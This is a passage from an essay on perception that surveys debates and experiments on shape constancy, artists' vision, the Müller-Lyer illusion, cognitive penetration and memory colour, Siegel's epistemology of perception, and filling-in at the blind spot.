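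This person went about halfway from the outline to the real shape. Without the logarithms, the score would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. One reason to prefer logarithms is that the score should not depend on which side of the ellipse comes first. If we divide height by width instead, the three numbers become 1, 2 and about 1.43. The score without logarithms is then 0.57, while the logarithmic score is still 0.49. The ratio is unreliable at small angles, because the projected and real shapes are nearly the same and a tiny change in the match changes the score a lot.

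We cannot tell from a score of 0.49 what the person experienced. The disc may have looked like an ellipse of 0.7, in which case the person saw neither its real shape nor its outline. Or they may have seen both and compromised, or seen only the round disc and guessed the outline poorly. A group can average about half if some members match the outline exactly and the others choose a circle. As with matching colours, the result depends heavily on whether the experimenter asks for the outline, the real shape or just "what you see".

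### Ruskin's innocent eye and Gombrich's reply

People who draw for a living have practised matching the outline for years, so we might expect them to see it better. In *The Elements of Drawing* (1857), John Ruskin wrote that the technical power of painting depends on recovering the "innocence of the eye", meaning the ability to see flat patches of colour as a child might, without thinking of what they stand for. His example was a lawn partly in sunlight. Most people call it all green because they know it is grass, but Ruskin said the sunlit parts are really a dusty yellow, and a good painter sees this at once.

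If Ruskin was right, the ellipse is in everyone's experience and training removes what hides it. Shallo and Rock made a similar suggestion about size. According to *‘Seeing’ proximal representations*, they held that the size of the retinal image influences infants more than adults, because people learn to disregard it as they grow up. But painters have long used devices such as Dürer's window, a frame through which the artist views the scene with one eye and copies its outlines onto a flat surface. Someone using it can draw the ellipse correctly however the coin looks to them. The device would be less useful if practice alone could make the ellipse plain to see.

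The art historian Ernst Gombrich rejected the idea of the innocent eye in *Art and Illusion* (1960). He argued that the techniques painters learn do not improve their perception. In his phrase, "making comes before matching". The painter puts down a first attempt, compares it with the subject, and changes whatever looks wrong. Constancy affects how the painter sees both the subject and the picture, so the painter can correct the picture without seeing the retinal image.

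Suppose a painter is drawing a coin turned through 60 degrees and first makes the ellipse 0.7 times as wide as it is high. The drawing then shows a coin turned through only about 45 degrees, because the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. The painter sees that the drawn coin is facing her too directly, so she narrows it until the two coins seem turned by the same amount. The ellipse will then be close to 0.5 times as wide as it is high. Because she is comparing one apparently round, tilted coin with another, she could draw a good ellipse this way even if Schwitzgebel is right that the coin does not look elliptical at all. The method isn't perfect, because a drawing also looks flat and may give a weaker impression of depth than the real coin.

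### Painters in the laboratory

In 1932 Thouless reported that artists came closer than other people to the projected outline. Later researchers, including Dale Cohen and Aaron Kozbelt, also found that people who drew more accurately tended to be less affected by constancy and by an object's surroundings. These findings only weakly favour Ruskin. Drawing may not have improved these people's perception, since they may have taken up drawing because they already perceived accurately. Some of the tests also had people draw their answers, which gave people with drawing skill an advantage.

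In *Do artists see their retinas?*, Perdreau and Cavanagh (2011) gave 14 people with no training in art, 9 art students in Paris and 14 professional artists the same three on-screen tasks, none of which involved drawing. In the first, people adjusted the height of one cylinder to match another that stood in a drawn corridor, where it seemed further away and therefore larger. They were told to answer as if measuring it with their fingers. In the second, they adjusted the lightness of a patch to match one lying in a shadow, and were told to imagine looking at it through a tube. An artist who could see the retinal image should have been able to ignore the corridor and the shadow.

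In the third task, people searched for a square with a notch cut out of it. When the notch fitted against a circle, the shape looked like a whole square partly hidden behind the circle, which made it hard to find among squares that were whole or looked whole. Someone who could see the shapes as they fall on the retina should have spotted the notch quickly, however many other shapes there were. Someone who had learned to correct for the illusion shape by shape would have taken longer with every shape added. The other two tasks could not distinguish between these two abilities.

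Artists did no better than non-artists on any of the tasks. Perdreau and Cavanagh (2013), in *Is artists' perception more veridical?*, conclude that artists have no special access to the retinal image and no learned way of recovering it. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of training, particularly as three different tasks gave the same result. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, and none of the tasks used a tilted shape. Burge and Burge say that with training, and perhaps talent, people can learn to report projected shape without the usual bias. That could still be true even if training doesn't help with size or lightness.

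### What training seems to change

There is better evidence that training, or the ability that goes with it, affects attention and memory. Perdreau and Cavanagh proposed in 2013 that artists remember the structure of objects in a form useful for drawing. In 2015 they had experts and novices copy a polygon while the original and the copy appeared in turn, and secretly changed one or the other while it was out of view. The experts remembered both better. Researchers have also linked drawing skill to the ability to switch attention between the parts of a figure and the whole. These results fit Gombrich's account, because a painter who makes and corrects has to remember a shape while looking from the subject to the paper, and judge a single angle without losing track of the whole figure.

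Training also teaches things that have little to do with looking, such as how to hold up a pencil to measure a proportion, and that a circle in perspective is an ellipse. Someone who knows this rule can draw a plausible coin without looking at one. Artists also don't always aim for the geometrical outline. In 2014, Baldwin and colleagues compared artists' pictures of space with geometrical projections and found that the artists' versions matched viewers' experience better. So an artist who draws a plate rounder than its projection may be trying to make it look right.

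Training clearly changes how people draw, and probably what they attend to and remember while drawing. It may also change how the coin looks, but there is little evidence so far that it does. A painter who says the coin looks elliptical to her may be describing her experience or what she would put on the paper, and after years of practice she might not notice the difference.

The search for an ellipse would make a useful test here. If the tilted coin looks more elliptical to painters than to other people, it should slow their search more, and neither drawing skill nor a wish to seem observant would explain that. Ideally, the same students would take the test before and after several years at art school, so that talent could not explain a change. Even then, Henke and Weksler could say that training had altered an unconscious stage of the search without changing how the coin looked to them.

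## How far belief reaches into experience

If training changes how a coin looks to a painter, it takes years. A belief can change in seconds, so it is easier to test whether how a thing looks changes with it. In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a figure with two lines of equal length. One line ends in ordinary arrowheads, with fins that fold back over the line. The other has fins that spread outwards from its ends, and it looks longer. It still looks longer to people who have measured both lines and know they are equal.

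Philosophers have used the figure against theories that treat experience as a kind of belief:

- After measuring, the viewer believes that the lines are equal.
- If she is thinking clearly, she does not also believe that they are unequal.
- Her experience still presents them as unequal.
- So her experience is not a belief that things are as it presents them.

Glüer can reject the third step, because she takes an experience to be a belief about how things look. On her view, the viewer believes that the lines look unequal, which is true and consistent with their being equal. But then the viewer's experience contains no mistake, even though it is natural to say that she sees the lines wrongly.

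Armstrong instead dropped the requirement of full belief. He said that a viewer who is not fooled still has an inclination to believe that the lines are unequal, but her other knowledge holds it in check, much as someone can feel like laughing and keep a straight face. This fits someone who has just seen the figure for the first time, but a psychologist who has drawn it a thousand times does not seem to have any such inclination. Armstrong could say that she is in a state that would produce the belief if she knew nothing about the figure. That is probably true, but his opponents can agree, since they think an experience is a state that produces beliefs in people who have no reason for doubt.

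### Believing both things at once

In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn rejects the second step. He defends a theory that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, on which an experience consists of a sensation and a belief caused by that sensation. In his example, Leah is looking at a green square. She automatically believes it is there, and she cannot stop believing it while her eyes are open and she is paying attention. If she becomes convinced that she is hallucinating, she gains a contrary belief, but the sensations continue and keep producing the old one. She *endorses* only the new belief, meaning that she counts it as hers and will assert and defend it. Likewise, someone who has measured Müller-Lyer's lines would believe both that they are unequal and that they are equal, but endorse only the second belief.

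Quilty-Dunn argues that perceptual beliefs form automatically. An animal that checked the sight of a tiger against everything else it knew would react slowly, and it is hard to explain how any mind could find the relevant knowledge in time. He also thinks people have beliefs they don't endorse elsewhere in life. For example, a passenger on the underground may notice herself edging away from a stranger because of a prejudice she sincerely rejects.

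An obvious difficulty is that the supposed belief about the lines has so little effect. The viewer doesn't say that they are unequal and wouldn't bet on it. Quilty-Dunn replies that a belief is a disposition to affect speech and action, and that other things can block a disposition. He adds that such beliefs may still have some of their usual effects, as when a virtual tiger frightens someone who knows that it isn't real. He also proposes testing whether people looking at a known illusion are slower to reject a sentence that describes it as real, which might show that they are overcoming a belief. But a delay would be hard to interpret, as it was with the tilted coins. The conflict between how the figure looks and what people know could slow them down whether or not its looking that way is a belief.

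His contrast between beliefs and "seemings" better shows what is at stake. Some philosophers hold that an experience includes a seeming, a state that presents something as so without being a belief. Suppose a carpenter wants to cover each line with a strip of wood and believes that a longer line needs a longer strip. If seeing the line as longer is believing that it is, her experience should give her some direct tendency to reach for the longer strip. If it is only a seeming, she would first have to form a belief based on it. An experiment might in principle detect that extra step.

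Quilty-Dunn claims only that known illusions do not refute the belief theory, and he makes a good case for this. But the belief he describes does not change after measurement with a ruler, and the person who has it will neither assert it nor rely on it. We usually count a state as a belief partly because evidence can change it. If evidence cannot change this state, it is not clear what the theory gains by calling it a belief.

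### Fodor and Pylyshyn on closed vision

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the same figure to argue about how the mind is built. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he proposed that vision is a module, a specialised system that can draw on only limited information. If vision could draw on everything the viewer knows, including the measurement, the lines would look equal. Fodor concluded that how things look can be "peculiarly unaffected" by what a person knows about them. He also had the philosophy of science in mind, because if theories don't affect vision, two astronomers with rival theories can look through the same telescope and see the same thing.

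Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, made the narrower claim that belief cannot affect *early vision*, the stage that works out shapes, colours, distances and movements before the viewer recognises what is there. Beliefs can still affect where she looks and what she attends to beforehand, and what she takes the thing to be afterwards. An astronomer's theory may therefore affect where she points the telescope and how she identifies the smudge she sees through it.

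The Müller-Lyer figure, like Gelb's black disc, supports these views but can't establish them, because a single case in which a belief fails to change an experience doesn't show that beliefs never do. Beliefs might also influence vision but carry very little weight when the light is good and the lines are sharp. In that case, their influence would be easier to detect when less visual information is available.

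### Whether the illusion depends on upbringing

Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich objected in 2006 that Fodor had chosen a bad example, since some people apparently do not see the illusion. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues had shown the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. The effect was large among students in Evanston, Illinois, and nearly absent among the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Segall proposed that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to treat the line with spreading fins as further away, and therefore longer. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, and folded fins resemble the near edge of a building.

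Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not produce the illusion. Much of their evidence comes from perceivers who have had no chance to learn about corners. Guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the two lines were equal, they chose the one with spreading fins. Nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, had been blind from birth with cataracts. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine picked the line with spreading fins as the longer in every version of the figure. Some may have been able to tell light from dark before the operation, but that falls far short of seeing the corners of rooms.

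The illusion also occurs in touch. When blindfolded people traced a raised version with a finger, the lines felt equal when one was about 30 per cent longer than the other, compared with 28 per cent for sight. People blind from birth feel the illusion as well. Figures made of rows of dots or semicircles instead of straight lines also produce it. Researchers who measured distances throughout photographs of open country found that lines with spreading fins tended to come from longer objects, and adding photographs with buildings did not change this result.

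Amir and Firestone also find fault with Segall's data. Several of his colleagues were unsure what their interpreters had told participants. The researchers discarded participants whose answers looked confused or who chose the line with spreading fins every time, which removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. The Bété of the Ivory Coast showed a very weak illusion but lived in rectangular houses. Rivers, who had tested colour vision in the Torres Strait, reported in 1905 that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle in southern India, saw a stronger illusion than English people did.

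The evidence from animals and newly sighted children makes it very hard to maintain that carpentry creates the illusion. We learn less from it about whether upbringing can make the illusion somewhat stronger or weaker, and researchers who have compared city dwellers with Namibian villagers now report large cultural differences with other figures. Whether upbringing has such an effect matters less to Fodor's argument about belief than McCauley and Henrich suggest. If years among rectangular houses did strengthen the illusion, they would do so slowly, through what people had looked at. A San hunter who saw no difference between the lines and a student who saw a large one could both measure them, and there is no reason to think that measuring would change how either saw them. Such an effect would be a bigger problem for Fodor's hope that all observers share the same observations.

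### Making a banana grey

*Cognitive penetration* is a change in perceptual experience itself caused by what the perceiver believes, wants or expects. The best evidence for it comes from colour. According to *Memory Color Effect Induced by Familiarity of Brand Logos*, the physiologist Ewald Hering was the first to claim that we see familiar things through the "spectacles" of the colours we remember them having. Early experiments mostly tested memory. In one, people picked the best match for green grass or red brick from 931 colour samples, and they chose a greener green and a redder red than the real things have. They did this without looking at the real things, so the result shows that people remember colours as stronger than they are, but not that they see them that way.

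In *Memory modulates color appearance*, Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006) showed 14 observers photographs of seven kinds of fruit, one at a time, on a plain grey background. The observers could shift all the colours in a photograph together, so that a banana might turn pink or blue but keep its natural shading. They adjusted each fruit until it looked grey in one task and until it looked natural in another. For comparison, they also made plain discs and patches of random texture look grey.

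They set the discs and patches close to a true grey. But they set the banana slightly towards blue, which is the opposite of yellow, and a banana that was exactly grey still looked yellowish to them. The other fruits gave similar results. To measure the effect, the researchers divided how far an observer had overshot by how far the fruit's typical colour lies from grey:

index = overshoot beyond the neutral setting / distance from the neutral setting to the typical colour

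If natural banana yellow lies 50 units from neutral and an observer stops 4 units on the blue side, the index is 4/50, or 8 per cent. The average index was 8.23 per cent, ranging from 4 to 13 per cent across fruits. All 14 observers overshot neutral. Hansen and colleagues estimated the effect at three to five times the smallest difference people can detect.

In 2012 the philosopher Fiona Macpherson argued for cognitive penetration using a 1965 experiment of this kind, in which John Delk and Samuel Fillenbaum cut hearts and other shapes from the same orange-red card. When people adjusted the background to match each shape, they chose a redder one for the hearts. If the hearts had looked no redder than the other shapes, people would have been looking at two different colours side by side and calling them the same. Macpherson thinks it unlikely that a belief about hearts could make anyone misjudge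 such an easy comparison, so she concludes that the hearts did look redder. The same reasoning applies to the bananas, which were surrounded by a grey background.

Macpherson also suggested how this could happen without belief entering early vision. The belief that hearts are red might lead someone to imagine red, and the imagined colour might then blend with the colour they see. In that case, Pylyshyn would be right about early vision, but the experience a person could report would still depend partly on belief.

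Belief may not be responsible, though. The observers in the banana experiment had just removed the yellow from the picture, so they did not believe it was yellow. They did believe that bananas are usually yellow, but vision might store a link between that shape and that colour without relying on any belief. The evidence on this is mixed. Blurring a picture of a fruit weakens the effect even when people still recognise the fruit, which suggests a simple link with shape or texture. But a plain disc has no such effect until it carries the name of Nivea, a skin cream sold in blue tins, which suggests that knowledge plays a part.

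### How a changed judgement can pass for a changed look

In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that no experiment had yet shown cognitive penetration. They listed six ways in which researchers can be misled:

- They may look for an effect only where their theory predicts one, and never where it predicts none.
- People may report a judgement when the question was about how something looks.
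- Participants may guess the purpose of the experiment and oblige. People wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but not when the experimenters gave them an innocent explanation for the backpack.
- The pictures may differ in brightness or some other simple feature as well as in meaning.
- A belief may change what people attend to.
- It may change what they remember or how fast they recognise a word, and leave the look of it alone.

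Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016), in *Memory colours affect colour appearance*, replied that none of these applied to their work, and they were right about several. The fruit stayed in view, so memory of its appearance played little part, and the plain discs show that the observers could find grey when no fruit was involved.

Valenti and Firestone (2019), in *Finding the "odd one out"*, thought that judgement and guesswork could still explain the result. "Grey" covers many shades, some warm and some cool, so an observer who wants to be sure of removing every trace of yellow from a banana may go a little too far. The size of the effect also made them suspicious. A later experiment measured it at 22 per cent for photographs of bananas, which would mean that a grey photograph looked about a fifth as colourful as a real banana, though most people would call the photograph grey.

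### Finding the odd one out

Valenti and Firestone therefore devised a task in which nobody had to name a colour. They borrowed four images from Witzel's *An Easy Way to Show Memory Color Effects* (2016): a grey disc, a grey banana, a bluish disc and a bluish banana. The bluish shade was the one people typically choose when they adjust the colour of a banana image until it looks grey. In Witzel's experiment, people asked which of two bananas was grey tended to choose the bluish one, but they didn't make this mistake with the discs.

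Valenti and Firestone showed 220 people three of the images at a time and asked which was a different colour from the other two. One combination was the grey disc, the bluish disc and the bluish banana. If the bluish banana looks grey, people should pick the bluish disc. If they see the colours more or less as they are, they should pick the grey disc. Among the 148 people who answered consistently, 68.9 per cent picked the grey disc and 1.4 per cent the bluish disc. The rest picked the banana, perhaps because they saw no difference in colour and chose the odd shape. The results for the other three combinations were also what we would expect if knowledge had no effect.

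People may have compared small patches of colour and ignored the bananas, so participants in a second experiment also had to remember where the bananas had been. The result was slightly clearer, with 73.9 per cent choosing the grey disc and 2.5 per cent the bluish one.

Valenti and Firestone then turned to the hearts. If hearts look redder than they are, an adjustable background in the shape of a heart should look redder too. For a heart on a heart the two effects should cancel out, and for a rectangle on a heart people should choose a less red background than usual. The averages for 363 people, in degrees of hue towards red from the true colour, were:

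| Shape to be matched | Shape of the background | Shift towards red |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Rectangle | 1.39° |
| Heart | Rectangle | 2.84° |
| Heart | Heart | 2.41° |
| Rectangle | Heart | 2.32° |

The difference between the top two rows confirms Delk and Fillenbaum's result. But if hearts looked redder, a heart on a heart should have scored the same as a rectangle on a rectangle, and a rectangle on a heart should have scored lower than either. Participants seem to have followed a rule such as "if there is a heart, choose something redder". When Valenti and Firestone repeated the experiment and asked people what they thought it was about, many described the original hypothesis almost exactly.

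This answers Macpherson better than a general warning about judgement would. She found it hard to believe that people would accept a visible mismatch, but they evidently accept a small one, since no single way of seeing hearts as redder fits all four rows. The evidence from bananas is less clear-cut. The odd-one-out task asks people to compare three things side by side, which may encourage them to go by hue alone, as some of Arend and Reeves's instructions did. The test could also miss an effect much weaker than the one in Witzel's experiment. Valenti and Firestone say that the experiments so far don't settle whether knowledge ever changes how a colour looks.

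### Expecting a colour in poor light

Defenders of memory colour have a theory that predicts when it should be strongest. A *prior* is what a perceiver expects before taking the present evidence into account. In *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect*, the effect comes from combining the eye's signal with what memory supplies about the object. A simple version of such a model is a weighted average:

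apparent colour = w × expected colour + (1 − w) × signalled colour

The weight *w* is larger when the signal is less reliable. On a scale where grey is 0 and banana yellow is 50, a weight of 0.08 would make a grey banana look 4 units yellow, and an observer would have to make it about 4.3 units blue for it to look grey. If poor light raised the weight to 0.4, the same banana would look 20 units yellow, which people would notice without special apparatus.

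In *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, Cohen, Rios and colleagues (2024) showed observers grey pictures of familiar things, printed on poster paper, in very dim light. They report an extremely strong memory colour effect, with observers saying that the things just looked colourful. Unfamiliar things showed no such effect, and neither did familiar ones in bright light, where Hansen and colleagues had reported a clear effect. So far Cohen and colleagues have published only a conference abstract, without figures. If the result holds up, Fodor's claim is too strong for dim light, and his critics were wrong to look for their evidence in bright light.

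A stranger result comes from another kind of poor light, the low-pressure sodium lamp once common in street lighting. It gives off light of practically one colour, so everything looks yellowish. Hasantash, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Paradoxical impact of memory on color appearance of faces*, had people match the colours of things under such a lamp. Knowing what a fruit was did not predict the match, but faces looked green and ill. Nobody expects a healthy face to be green, so people can't simply have seen the colour they believed faces to be. Hasantash and colleagues explain the green with a model in which the visual system compares the signal with a stored standard for faces. Something learned probably does affect the colour people see here, but not by making it match their belief.

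Müller-Lyer's lines also show that the prior that vision uses doesn't include everything a person believes. If the *w* in the weighted average reflected everything the viewer knew, a ruler measurement should outweigh the signal from the eye and make the lines look equal, but they still look unequal. Long familiarity with bananas may affect what a person sees even when a fact learned a minute ago doesn't. Whether to call this cognitive penetration or a habit of the visual system is still an open question, but the more it resembles a habit, the less it challenges Fodor's view.

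### Whether an expected sight can support the expectation

If belief sometimes changes how things look, people may mistake their own expectations for evidence. Siegel discusses such cases in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) and earlier work. In her best-known example, Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she decides she was right. Siegel thinks this experience gives Jill's belief less support than seeing an angry face normally would, and perhaps none. She compares it to gossip. If Jill tells Jack a rumour and he repeats it to her the next day, she has no more reason to believe it than before.

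Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose Jill starts out 60 per cent sure that Jack is angry, which is odds of 3 to 2. Normally an angry look might be four times as likely on an angry man as on a calm one. Seeing that look would then raise the odds to 12 to 2, and she should be about 86 per cent sure. But if her expectation would have made him look angry to her in either case, the look is no more likely when he is angry than when he is calm, so she should still be only 60 per cent sure.

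James Pryor and Michael Huemer defend a view that gives the opposite answer. They hold that when something seems true to a person, that gives them some justification for believing it, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. The origin of the experience matters only if the person has some inkling of it. Jill has no idea that her belief has affected what she sees. If another woman had exactly the same experience because Jack really was scowling, it would be odd to call her reasonable and Jill unreasonable, since each is responding to an angry-looking face in the only way that makes sense to her.

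This is persuasive about whether to blame Jill, but the arithmetic concerns how far her experience indicates that Jack is angry. Siegel can accept that Jill has done her best and still deny that she has gained good evidence. Siegel can also point out that we judge beliefs this way. If Jill had formed a suspicion out of jealousy and then forgotten why, any conclusions she drew from it would still be poorly supported, however natural they seemed to her.

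Her opponents will object to the comparison because a belief responds to reasons, and so can be reasonable or unreasonable, whereas an experience just happens to a person. Siegel's boldest claim is that experiences can be rational or irrational too, because they can result from inference. She holds that a person can infer without noticing or being able to say what the inference was. This goes beyond Helmholtz, who wanted to explain how perception comes about, whereas Siegel holds that a bad inference that leads to an experience counts against the perceiver. Whether it should depends on how much the process resembles the perceiver's own reasoning. If the process is more like the simple mechanism that makes Gelb's disc look white, it can go wrong without being irrational.

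The Müller-Lyer figure seems at first to be a problem for Siegel's view. The lines still look unequal despite conclusive evidence that they are equal, and nobody considers a viewer less rational for that. Siegel can answer that Jill's experience is at fault because an unreasonable belief contributed to it, and that the lines look unequal without any such belief. Nor does her view condemn every experience influenced by what a person knows. A radiologist's training may make a tumour stand out on an X-ray, and if tumours really do look like that, the training makes the experience better evidence.

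The experiments bear on how many real cases fit Siegel's description. If Firestone and Scholl are right, someone like Jill probably sees a neutral face and judges it to be angry. Pryor and Huemer could then agree with Siegel that her belief is badly supported, because the face never looked angry. Or she may notice the crease between Jack's eyebrows and miss his friendly tone, so that what she perceives is real but incomplete. She could say "he looked angry" in any of these cases, and asking her again would not show which one had occurred. To find out whether Jack was angry, it would be better to ask someone who had not expected him to be, since a second witness who shared Jill's suspicion would add very little.

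## The blind spot, and reports of what the eye did not receive

When Jill misreads Jack's face, light from his face still reaches her retina and produces a signal. But each eye has a blind spot, a small area that sends the brain no signal because it has no cells that respond to light. The nerve fibres that run from the retina to the brain all leave the eye there.

The blind spot lies about 15 degrees from the point a person is looking at, to the right for the right eye and to the left for the left. On a sheet of paper 30 cm away, this is a distance of:

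30 cm × tan 15° ≈ 8 cm

Readers can find the blind spot by drawing a small cross on white paper and a black disc, half a centimetre wide, 8 cm to the right of the cross. If they close the left eye, hold the sheet about 30 cm away and look steadily at the cross with the right eye, the disc should vanish, perhaps after a small change in the distance. The measurements needn't be exact, because the blind spot is about 5 degrees across and covers nearly 3 cm of the paper. The disc is visible again at 20 cm, where it is 22 degrees from the cross, and at 50 cm, where it is only 9 degrees away.

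People seldom notice the blind spot in daily life because each eye sees what the other misses. But Pessoa (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, points out that someone who looks at evenly coloured paper with one eye experiences no gap either. Crawford (2004), in *Is What You See What You Get?*, describes a version in which a black bar runs through the blind spot and seems unbroken.

### Lichtenberg's spoon

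Lichtenberg found a way to make two marks disappear at once, one in each eye's blind spot, and described it in a letter to the anatomist Samuel Thomas Sömmerring. The editors printed part of the letter in *Ueber das Licht*. He drew two small black circles six or seven inches apart on white paper and made a pinprick halfway between them. He then looked at the pinprick with both eyes, holding the curved back of a tablespoon against the tip of his nose so that neither eye could see the circle on the far side. At the right distance, which would be about 30 cm, both circles disappeared and he saw the whole sheet white.

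He became skilled at this and says it gave him much pleasure. He could make a bright star vanish by closing his left eye and moving his gaze slowly to the left of the star. He also tried it with the moon and once, unwisely, with the sun, and noticed at least a change in them.

Lichtenberg finds it strange that when a circle vanishes in the blind spot, its place seems to have the colour of the ground around it, and one sees no gap. But he then asks what colour a gap could have. One sees nothing there, whereas "whoever sees black really sees something". He calls the sensation of black a feeling that the organ of sight is inactive. The sun doesn't look black to his ear when he turns it to the sun, because the ear sees nothing.

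This explains why there is no black hole in the paper, but not why that part of the paper looks white. People see nothing behind their heads either, yet the space there doesn't seem to take on the colour of the wall in front of them. The blind spot, by contrast, is surrounded by visible paper. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, remarks that nobody can perceive an edge without representing both sides of it. A visible gap would need an edge, so the viewer would have to represent something inside the gap too.

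Lichtenberg's two observations are hard to reconcile. If one sees nothing where the circle was, it is unclear what seems white. He might have answered, as he did about linen at dusk, that one infers the white and takes it for a sensation, but he doesn't say so here.

### Whether the brain supplies the missing part

*Filling-in* is psychologists' name for the appearance of colour or pattern in a region from which the eye receives no signal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the name had misled them. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), he compares two ways of storing a picture on a computer. A bit-map records a colour for every point, so a blue square a thousand points wide takes a million entries. A program can instead store the square's outline with the single label "blue". If no information arrives from a patch in the middle, the bit-map will have empty entries until something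 fills them, but the label already covers everything inside the outline.

Dennett thinks vision often works with labels. Someone who enters a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe sees hundreds of Marilyns, although vision away from the centre of gaze is too coarse to tell Marilyn from a blob of the same shape. He concludes that the visual system identifies a few portraits and labels the rest "more Marilyns", without producing a detailed copy of each. He similarly thinks the brain simply neglects the blind spot. It has never received signals from that part of the retina, so none of its processes depend on them, and getting no evidence from a place is different from getting evidence of a hole there.

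The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher Patricia Churchland replied that the visual system does add something. If they are right, brain cells that correspond to the blind region should respond when a pattern seems to cross it, and completion might also take time or affect other visual processes at that place. On Dennett's view, those cells need not respond. He agreed that experiments had to decide such questions, since introspection reveals what the brain represents but not how. Discussing a different illusion, he said he would be impressed if someone showed a colour spreading slowly from its border into an empty area.

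Most of the experimental evidence is against him. *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* (Revina, 2020) reports that completion in the blind spot seems to occur as early as V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. V1 is laid out roughly as a map of the visual field. The part of the map for one eye's blind spot normally receives signals from the other eye, so it contains working cells that could respond to a completed pattern.

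There is also behavioural evidence. When a person's two eyes are shown different pictures, the person sees them alternately, and the new picture often spreads across the old one like a wave. Revina cites an experiment in which these waves crossed the blind spot but not an artificial gap of the same size elsewhere. If the brain merely neglected the blind spot, we would expect the waves to stop there too, unless its two sides behave as if they were next to each other.

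Ramachandran and Richard Gregory (1991) had people look steadily at a point about 6 degrees from a small grey square on a background of twinkling dots. After about five seconds the square vanished, and the twinkling seemed to cover its place. The delay suggests a gradual process. But the eye was receiving light from the square the whole time, so the result may not apply to the blind spot.

Dennett could still be right that there is no inner picture for anyone to look at. *Finding out about filling-in* argues that some kinds of completion involve activity spreading across the brain's visual maps, so the brain does more than ignore an absence. But *Filling-in is for finding out* (1998), a reply to commentators, rejects the idea that what a person experiences must match a picture somewhere in the brain. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* likewise says that Dennett was wrong about the neurophysiology,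 but that labels and point-by-point completion could each be compatible with people's experience.

We therefore can't tell from the physiology whether Lichtenberg saw white where the circles had been or only judged that he did. Dennett thinks there is no such difference, and finds no coherent meaning in the claim "I don't just think that it seems pink to me; it really seems pink". The vanished disc is awkward for him, as Müller-Lyer's lines are for belief theories, because the place still seems white to a reader who knows that the disc is there. He can answer, much as Glüer would, that the reader judges only that it *seems* white. His opponents will say that she judges this because of how the paper looks to her, which is what he wants to do without.

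### Choosing the pattern nobody could see

Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested whether people can tell a completed pattern from one they really see. If they can't, they should show no preference between the two, but if they have some sense of the difference, they should trust the one they really see.

Participants saw two striped discs, one on each side of the point they were looking at. Some discs had the same stripes throughout, while others had a small central inset with stripes running the other way. Participants had to choose the disc without an inset. Shutter glasses let the experimenters show each disc to only one eye. The left disc, for example, might go to the left eye, where its centre fell on the blind spot, or to the right eye, which could see all of it. The inset was 2.4 degrees wide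 and fitted inside the blind spot, so a disc with an inset looked continuous when its centre fell there.

In the first experiment, 24 people chose correctly in 98.8 per cent of trials in which they could see an inset. In the important trials, one disc lay across a blind spot, the other was fully visible, and both looked continuous. The visible disc was the safe choice because the other could conceal an inset in the blind spot. But people tended to choose the disc across the blind spot. Ehinger and colleagues estimated the preference at 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 21.

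Neither of their hypotheses had predicted this, so they ran four more experiments to look for other explanations:

- People might prefer anything on the outer side of an eye's view, where vision is somewhat better. In the second experiment, the preference was 12.5 per cent at the blind spot and 6.6 per cent at a place above it. In the third, it was 13.2 per cent at the blind spot and less than 5 per cent at places on either side.
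- They might simply like the disc at the blind spot. But when the task was to choose the disc *with* an inset, they leaned towards the fully visible one, by 7.7 per cent.
- They might have learned that they never saw an inset at the blind spot. The last experiment also never showed one at the place above it, and the preference there was still much weaker, at 5.8 per cent against 14.5.

The experimenters recruited 175 people and analysed the results of 100. They dismissed 56 people for making three or more mistakes in a simple screening test, and many of these people had reported insets in discs that had none. Dismissing them makes the results less representative, but probably didn't create the preference, because the screening showed only one disc at a time.

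The paper's title claims rather too much. Participants chose the better example of an unbroken pattern, but were not asked which disc seemed more real or how confident they were. The disc across the blind spot may have looked slightly more regular. Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that signals from a visible disc contain some noise, whereas the blind spot sends no signal that could conflict with what the surrounding stripes lead the brain to expect. A faint irregularity in the visible disc might then look a little like an inset.

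That explanation could fit the views of both Dennett and his critics. If the visual system labels the whole disc "striped", the blind spot can never send a signal that conflicts with the label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people choose than about whether the brain fills anything in.

Other studies have examined confidence more directly, and their results don't all agree. In dim light people rely on rods, which are missing from the very centre of the retina, yet they are overconfident about what they see there. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* suggests that a general preference for filled-in information may be part of the reason. But *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people have low confidence when they complete an object partly hidden behind something else. One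 plausible reason is that they can see what is blocking the object, so they know that part of it is hidden.

### Colour draining from the edge of a scene

People can also fail to notice when something disappears from a part of the scene where their eyes work normally. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, had 160 people use virtual-reality headsets to look around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsing or dancers in a street. The headset tracked each person's gaze, and seven seconds into the fifth scene, colour began to fade from everything outside a circle centred on where they were looking. Five seconds later, everything outside the circle was entirely grey, and it stayed grey for the scene's last eight seconds.

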